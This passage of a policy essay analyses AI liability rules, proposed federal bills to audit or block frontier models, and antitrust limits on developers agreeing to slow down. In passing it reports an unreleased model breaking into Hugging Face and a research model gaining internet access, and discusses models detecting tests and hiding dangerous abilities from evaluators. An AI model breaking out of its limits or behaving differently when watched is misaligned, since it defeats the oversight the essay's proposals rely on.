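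Several parties may share the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Dividing the penalty can weaken the incentive for all of them to be careful. In the two-firm example, a penalty above 2 stopped a careful firm from rushing, so a penalty of 3 would work. But if a court assigns 60% of that penalty to the developer and 40% to the deployer, the developer expects to pay only 1.8 and rushes. One solution is to let the victim collect the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves, but the developer's final share must still be large enough to affect its choices.

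Contracts can undo a court's division of liability. The Future of Life Institute says that frontier developers use them to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model. This recreates the problem that Laufer and colleagues found with weak standards, where the developer leaves safety to its business partner. The AI LEAD Act would restrict such terms. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), it would also let a deployer leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, unless the deployer misused the system or modified it without permission.

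Liability is harder still to assign for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A stranger can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see it happen or withdraw the model. If the developer stays liable, cautious companies with money to lose will probably stop publishing weights, and developers beyond the reach of American courts will carry on. But if publishing a model ends the developer's liability, companies could publish their models to avoid the law. The EU exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any business activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. That gives the victim someone to sue, but it puts the cost on a company that may not have been able to find the flaw. Strict liability for published weights would also conflict with the advice of Choi and colleagues, who want more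 open models to shrink the reward for being first.

Delay makes every award less effective. If a developer expects a 20% yearly return, an award of 3 paid after five years is worth only about 1.2 on the day of release, which is too little to stop it from rushing. The award would have to be about 5 to deter it. Even that may not be enough if a start-up doubts that it will exist in five years, or if its managers expect to have left.

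### Does liability favour large firms?

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Daniel Lyons (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that special rules for AI protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain, because those companies can pay for audits, lawyers and insurance, while start-ups and nonprofits often can't. He also warns that the risk of lawsuits will discourage businesses from using AI even where it would make fairer decisions than people do. He would apply the same law to a biased algorithm as to a biased manager.

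Lyons's main examples are laws in Colorado and New York City on discrimination by AI. Those laws make companies take precautions or pay for audits whether or not anyone gets hurt, and such costs do fall hardest on small firms. Damages are different because a company owes them only if it harms someone. But defending a lawsuit costs money even if the company wins, so Lyons's point still partly applies.

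For the largest harms, liability favours small firms. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer with $1 billion in assets expects to pay only $1 million, a hundredth of what the larger developer does. The risky work may therefore move to companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it would also raise the barrier that worries Lyons.

Whatever the liability rules, someone has to bear the risk of harm from AI systems. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on the website Hyperdimensional, is sceptical of using lawsuits to create a race to the top in safety. But it grants that supporters of the idea have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should carry all these risks. Clear liability for developers would help many small companies, because most use AI models rather than train them.

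### The request for an exemption

AI labs have reportedly asked the US government for an exemption from liability, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea in September 2026. He told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability laws will work better than new rules.

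A 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis shows what a limited exemption could look like. PYMNTS reports that it would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, but only if the developers publish a description of the model and its key design specifications. Professionals would get more information but take on most of the risk. A doctor might use that information to choose a safer product, but the developer would have much less financial reason to fix a flaw that the doctor couldn't spot.

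Refusing to exempt developers from liability doesn't by itself make them liable. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. If Weil is right about the gaps in current law, developers are already in effect exempt from liability for some of the harm their AI agents do to third parties, and will remain so until a court or Congress closes those gaps.

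## Federal bills to audit or block AI models before release

A lawsuit makes a developer pay only after the harm, and only up to what it owns. Several members of Congress want outsiders to examine the most capable models earlier, and want the government to be able to block dangerous ones. Most of their proposals would still let a developer release a model without anyone's approval. The clearest exception is a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, which would keep a model off the market until it passed an independent audit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, but none of these proposals is law yet.

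### How a compulsory test changes the race

In the two-firm example, a firm that rushed while its rival was careful earned 8 because it reached customers first. A compulsory test removes that head start. A developer that skips three months of safety work and then fails the test cannot sell its model until it does the work, and its rival launches in the meantime.

A test can discourage rushing even if some rushed models pass. Suppose careful models always pass, and a rushed model that fails reaches the market second. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 6 for taking care, 8 for rushing a model that passes, and 1 for rushing one that fails. If half of rushed models pass, rushing earns 4.5 on average, so care is better. Rushing is better only if more than 71% pass. If the rival is already rushing, the test has to be stricter and fail more than half of rushed models to make care the better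 choice, assuming that two firms that both fail earn 6 each, as if both had been careful.

Like any minimum standard, the test must also cover every serious rival. Its effect also depends heavily on what happens when officials do nothing. If a model needs approval, delay keeps it off the market, but if officials can only block a model, it can go on sale while they delay, and the first firm keeps its head start.

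### The House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, who later drafted the CLAIM Act, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its duties for frontier developers largely mirrored the state disclosure laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, and it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The 269-page draft also covered workers, cybersecurity and research, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

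Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced an updated version of the frontier part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). An online analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" that now has "a big stick attached". For the largest developers, it would work like this:

1. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department licenses private evaluators, who must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
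2. Any frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years hires one of them, and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
3. The evaluator reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator then has a week to judge whether the plan is good enough.
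4. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
5. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

These steps don't require a developer to pass an evaluation before releasing a model. The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model, and an evaluator that decides an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds must warn the department within seven days. But a developer in a close race can still launch first and deal with the evaluator's concerns afterwards.

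The standard also lets developers skip safety work that would benefit the public. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Two more months of work might halve the risk, reducing the expected harm by $5 billion, and cost $1 billion in delayed benefits. The public would gain from the wait, but the standard wouldn't require the developer or its rival to do the work.

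The commerce secretary's emergency power is stronger. An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and can cover a model still in training. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. Only the federal district court in Washington can review a final order, and the court must uphold any order it doesn't find arbitrary or unlawful.

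The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, or about $178 million a day. The fine would be less than 6% of that. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more to managers.

### Two approaches in the Senate

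Senate leaders have been negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could enforce such a duty before anyone was hurt, but a developer could argue for months about what was reasonable.

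The negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is not part of those talks and published her own framework on 7 October. She proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write measurable safety standards and that government and independent experts test models continuously. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe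 and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

This framework comes closest to the compulsory test in the example. It also divides the work sensibly. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while private testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. But the framework has no legislative text, and the aide said enforcement still had to be worked out.

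### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would require large developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Independent evaluators would review each developer's risk report and publish their conclusions, including whether the report's redactions were justified.

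A government agency could then fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to limit that power. Under one, the agency would have to win a lawsuit before it could act, though it might be allowed to take temporary measures against imminent risks.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research no longer counted. The government would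 have to prove the danger to a court, and evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Cantwell | Anthropic, June | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; only the largest developers need a licensed evaluator | The most advanced models | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Frontier developers |
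| **Who tests** | Licensed private evaluators | Undecided | Government and independent experts | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Registered private evaluators |
| **Standard** | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Duty of care | NIST standards | No significant catastrophic risk | No imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Who may block** | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | The government, to an undecided extent | Release waits for a successful audit | A government agency, for listed violations | A court, at the government's request |
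| **Role of courts** | Review final orders | Hear developers' challenges | Not specified | Several options, from appeals to prior approval | Must agree before a block |

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason. The bill sets no test that a banned system could pass to be allowed.

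A ban gives developers little reason to cut back on safety in a race to build a system, because none of them may build or sell it. Regulators also don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. That makes a ban attractive if nobody knows how to make such a system safe. But someone still has to decide which systems have the forbidden traits, so a ban needs tests too. If Reason is right that the bill would cover existing AI, it would force a recall of products that many people use and be much harder to pass.

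### Aircraft inspectors or licensed auditors

Dario Amodei proposes regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A manufacturer must show the FAA that a new aircraft design meets published standards before airlines can fly it, and the agency can ground the aircraft later. Amodei wants governments to have similar powers to block or reverse the release of frontier models.

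Anthropic's framework is weaker than the aviation regulation to which the company compares it. The FAA must approve an aircraft before it can fly, whereas under the framework a developer can sell a model unless an agency finds a violation. Cantwell's proposal is closer to aviation regulation than Anthropic's is.

Aviation also differs from AI in ways that would cause problems for any version of this approach. Aircraft standards rest on decades of engineering and crash investigations, while Anthropic itself describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and it can cause harm before it is released. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but they can't withdraw a model from use once people have downloaded its weights.

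Even the FAA depends heavily on the companies it regulates. It delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in 2019. Amodei thinks AI may soon be less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material, which would call for stricter rules. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would sort AI into hazard levels, as the government does with nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level.

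The main alternative to a government inspector is what Amodei calls "regulatory markets". The government decides what level of safety it wants and authorises private evaluators, who compete to find good ways to test for it. They can change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. The FRONTIER Act encourages such updates by requiring licence applicants to explain how their tests will keep pace with the technology, and by letting the under secretary revoke the licence of an evaluator whose methods are out of date.

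But evaluators could also race to the bottom, because developers would choose and pay them, as platforms choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act. The small number of customers makes this worse. If five developers are large enough to need an evaluator, each is a fifth of the market.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This threat is serious if the under secretary regularly checks evaluators' work, and the bill allows extra assessments at any time. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because evaluators are immune from claims over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but this immunity leaves the risk of losing their licence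 as almost the only check on evaluators.

Anthropic suggests having government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, with evaluators paid from a common fund. Random assignment would address the problem most directly, because developers could not reward lenient evaluators with more work. The bill Anthropic circulated in October would instead let developers pay evaluators themselves, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

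There are also too few evaluators. Most of the institutions that such a system would need do not exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That report assessed an OpenAI proposal whose evaluators could not block a release. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department about six months to write its licensing rules. Once the department licensed the first available evaluator, developers would have up to a year to hire one. Regular assessments might therefore begin more than 18 months after the bill became law.

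### Tests that miss dangers

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for every proposal that relies on testing. In the example, a test that failed half of rushed models was nearly enough to stop a race. If models hide dangerous abilities from every tester, rushed and careful models pass equally often, and the test doesn't affect whether developers rush.

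Tests can also be too strict. In June the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's new Fable 5 model, citing a jailbreak, a way of getting around its safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global. If Anthropic was right, the government's standard would have failed even models that were safe enough to sell, but if the government was right, Anthropic's own testing had missed or underestimated a serious danger. The two sides began working on a common way to judge jailbreaks only after the restrictions were in place.

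Supporters of review can reply that a weak test is better than none, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to keep monitoring after a release. Anthropic's framework would not let developers use a pass to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they would still have a financial reason to look for dangers that their evaluators had missed. These are good answers for a product that a developer can withdraw, but not for published weights, which can't be withdrawn.

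### Dangers before release

The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a test at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. A release test also leaves developers with part of the reward for rushing. Choi and colleagues argued that going first is an advantage partly because AI can help build its own successor, and a developer can use its model for that without releasing it.

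The FRONTIER Act addresses this better than most laws about AI. Its evaluators would also have to assess the risks of internal use, and the commerce secretary could halt a training run. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whereas California's law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach would therefore have been much more likely to require a report under the FRONTIER Act.

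However, a developer may train and use several models in the six months between reports. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing examiners inside developers, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. The examiners could see a dangerous experiment in time to stop it. But they might grow too close to the people they worked with every day, and a developer would have to trust them with its most valuable secrets.

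### Political misuse of a power to block

A president could use the power to block models to punish a company or help its rival. Critics gained a reason to worry about this in June, when the administration used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's models. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that a bipartisan group of House members asked why the administration had restricted Anthropic's models and whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

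The government was already blocking models without a law that said when it could do so. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, this created a licensing system in practice. The only formal system was voluntary assessments, which a June executive order had told agencies to develop (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A statute could limit a president's power to block models as well as restrain developers.

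The FRONTIER Act would do some of this. Its emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and defend the evidence at a hearing. But the secretary answers to the president, and a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court except by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could lose up to 45 days to its rivals before a judge considered the evidence.

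Anthropic's June framework has a stronger safeguard. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an assessment that found a significant danger, and not on its own view of the risk. But officials who spotted a danger before the evaluators did might be unable to stop it. Requiring a court's approval first, as in the October draft, increases both the protection and the delay.

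### Does regulation protect the leaders?

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences in America. He predicts long queues for testing and says the rules would handicap the United States against China. He also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, keeping out start-ups and open models.

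Queues are a danger under a system like Cantwell's. If evaluators took models in the order they arrived, developers would race to submit them, and a shortage of evaluators could hold up safe models for months. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring decisions within a fixed time and funding enough evaluators. The FRONTIER Act avoids queues only because developers don't have to wait for approval.

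Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain size. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds support this, since it would require a licensed evaluator only for large developers, such as one that spends $10 billion on AI over three years. Medium-sized developers would need a simpler annual audit. If a full evaluation cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.6% of the large developer's AI budget, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million a year. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Restaurants are a weak comparison because opening one doesn't take billions of dollars. But because competing in AI does, the price of computing power probably keeps out more firms than an audit would.

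Safety advocates, by contrast, thought Anthropic's October bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Hashim worries that passing a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a stronger one later.

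Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as the company's request, and that negotiations can start from it. Anthropic also conceded that some of the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

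The critics have the better argument about the blocking power. Anthropic's framework said there should be a way to block models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The draft required the risk to be imminent, and a model that helps someone build a weapon over 18 months might not qualify until it was too late. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but it lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the decision later.

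Sacks's charge and the advocates' charge could both be partly true, because a leading developer benefits both from rules that are expensive for challengers and from rules that rarely stop its own releases. To check whether a bill favors leading developers, lawmakers can ask which companies would have to change their plans under it. A standard that every leading developer already meets would not slow a race between them.

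### What the new Congress may do

As of early December, each proposal stands as follows:

- **Great American AI Act:** It remained a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier section. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced that bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it was still in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
- **Senate negotiators' bill:** They had published no text by mid-September. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.
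- **Cantwell's framework:** It may become more than one bill.
- **Anthropic's draft:** No member of Congress has adopted it as a bill, and the company has said it will revise it.
- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** Congress has not passed it.

If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act or the ban before it ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats won control of both its houses in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would give her considerable control over which AI bills reach the Senate floor.

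That makes compulsory testing more likely than it was in the summer, but the president can still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In November, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* said strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would need Donald Trump's signature. Bloomberg reported the same month that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

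The most plausible law is therefore something like the FRONTIER Act, which already had Republican sponsors, with a larger role for government testers. Cantwell wants the national laboratories involved, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. A rule that no model may go on sale without a successful audit will be harder to pass, and a general ban harder still. In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the new Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A developer can pursue this without releasing anything.

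## Agreements among AI developers to slow down, and antitrust law

Developers could also agree to slow down without waiting for Congress. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly backed a slower pace. Six days later, four customers sued, arguing that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly violate the same antitrust law that forbids price-fixing. The customers may well lose, but antitrust law is still an obstacle to any pause that developers could trust one another to keep.

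### From a petition to a lawsuit

In July, employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

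On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that developers must slow down now. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei reports that evaluators had started work there by November. The second step needs an agreement between competitors, and Amodei wrote that the government would have to "issue a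 narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

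Customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They say that an agreement to slow down makes those subscriptions less valuable, and they are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the agreement.

In their complaint, the customers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The customers use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan might be illegal, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

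### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A plaintiff must first show substantial harm in a particular market. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved that benefit with less harm to competition.

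A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and usually agreements to restrict output, are illegal per se, or in themselves. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement harmed competition, and the court won't consider the companies' reasons for making it. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, and executives face up to ten years in prison. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could condemn it without considering arguments about AI safety, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

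Courts sometimes make exceptions to the rule that agreements among competitors to limit output are automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams have to cooperate to some extent to hold games at all, though it still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product can't exist without cooperation, since they already sell it in competition with one another.

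Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body barred engineers from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so engineers who thought it too dangerous for their profession had to make their case to Congress.

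A further problem is that courts applying the rule of reason consider effects on competition, mainly in the market where the companies sell, while the main purpose of a pause is to prevent an externality, a disaster that could kill people who aren't the companies' customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

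### A credible pause is easier to prove

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a detailed plan for a joint pause, which Felstead uses to compare the legal risks. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Developers could commit to this in several ways:

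| Version | What developers promise | What keeps them to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Nothing; each decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| **Auditor-run** | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | The auditor's contract with each developer | Medium |
| **Contractual** | All agree with one another to pause | A contract between rivals | High, and perhaps illegal per se |

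Suppose a contract requires every developer to stop when any model fails a certain test, lets inspectors check that they have stopped, and fines any violator $1 billion. These terms would help a manager believe that a rival had really paused. They would also give a plaintiff's lawyer a written agreement in which competitors promise to hold back products and penalize any developer that doesn't. A vaguer promise is harder to attack in court, but rivals have less reason to believe it.

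The auditor-run version is a compromise, but one developer's failed test would still delay another's product. Courts can also find a conspiracy among companies that signed contracts only with a middleman. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five publishers that had each signed a similar contract with Apple to sell e-books.

An auditor could reduce the risk by telling rivals only whether a developer had kept its promise, and nothing about its next model. That would also keep rivals from learning how close the race is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams were less careful when they knew this.

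### Weak points in the customers' case

The *Buist* plaintiffs' biggest problem is that they don't have a written agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Praising an essay doesn't amount to promising to release a model later than planned. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, because it describes weeks of contact outside public view. But if the companies spent those weeks comparing safety tests, the contact doesn't show that any of them agreed to slow down.

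The customers must also show that they lost something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released more capable models in the two months after the suit, so the customers would have difficulty identifying one that subscribers should have had sooner. Their request for a court order has a better chance, because a threatened loss can be enough.

Another obstacle for the plaintiffs is that the law allows companies to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, but much of what Amodei and Altman said in September was about government policy, so the plaintiffs have to distinguish those statements from a private deal.

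The case was eleven weeks old in early December, and its first important test will be a motion to dismiss. If the case survives, the customers can demand internal documents, which might contain the evidence of an agreement that they now lack.

Fear of lawsuits like this may already limit safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may prevent similar tests on unreleased models. The need to protect trade secrets is another likely obstacle to such tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny can deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

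### Companies that paused alone

A developer that stops on its own makes no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks.

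OpenAI's second pause began two days after the customers sued. OpenAI had its own reason to pause, so the timing is weak evidence of a deal with rivals.

These pauses were short compared with the pace of AI progress. Felstead cites a finding by METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. OpenAI's 11-day pause lasted less than a tenth of that doubling time, and Anthropic's six-week pause lasted about a third of it.

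In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That may be as far as a company can safely go without a contract, and it still requires a way to check what the other developers are doing.

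### The carmakers and smog

Rivals can also use cooperation to delay safety work. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies shared patents royalty-free and allegedly agreed that none would install a device until all were ready.

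According to the government, the carmakers also agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by independent firms, and the carmakers then said they could fit their own to the 1966 models. The case ended later in 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing but had to refrain from the alleged conduct and license the patents royalty-free.

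AI developers could use talks about safety in the same way. If they agreed that none would adopt a costly safeguard, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, until all did, each would save money and the public would be less safe. An antitrust exemption should therefore cover agreements that set a minimum amount of safety work, but not agreements that set a maximum.

The EU punished a similar agreement in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, although the companies had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. EU competition law applies separately from US antitrust law, so a US waiver would not protect an agreement that affected European customers.

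EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they promote technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and the restrictions are indispensable. An agreement on common safety tests might qualify. A general slowdown would be harder to defend because it would hold back the progress that is supposed to justify the exception.

### Three years to talk about television violence

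The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 is an example of a narrow antitrust waiver. American broadcasters had dropped their shared code of conduct in the early 1980s, after the Justice Department sued over its limits on advertising. When Senator Paul Simon later urged the networks to work together to reduce violence on television, they replied that antitrust law prevented them from doing so.

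Congress responded with an antitrust exemption, lasting three years from December 1990, that let people in the television industry discuss and agree on voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm from violent programmes. The exemption covered nothing else and did not protect any agreement that led to a boycott.

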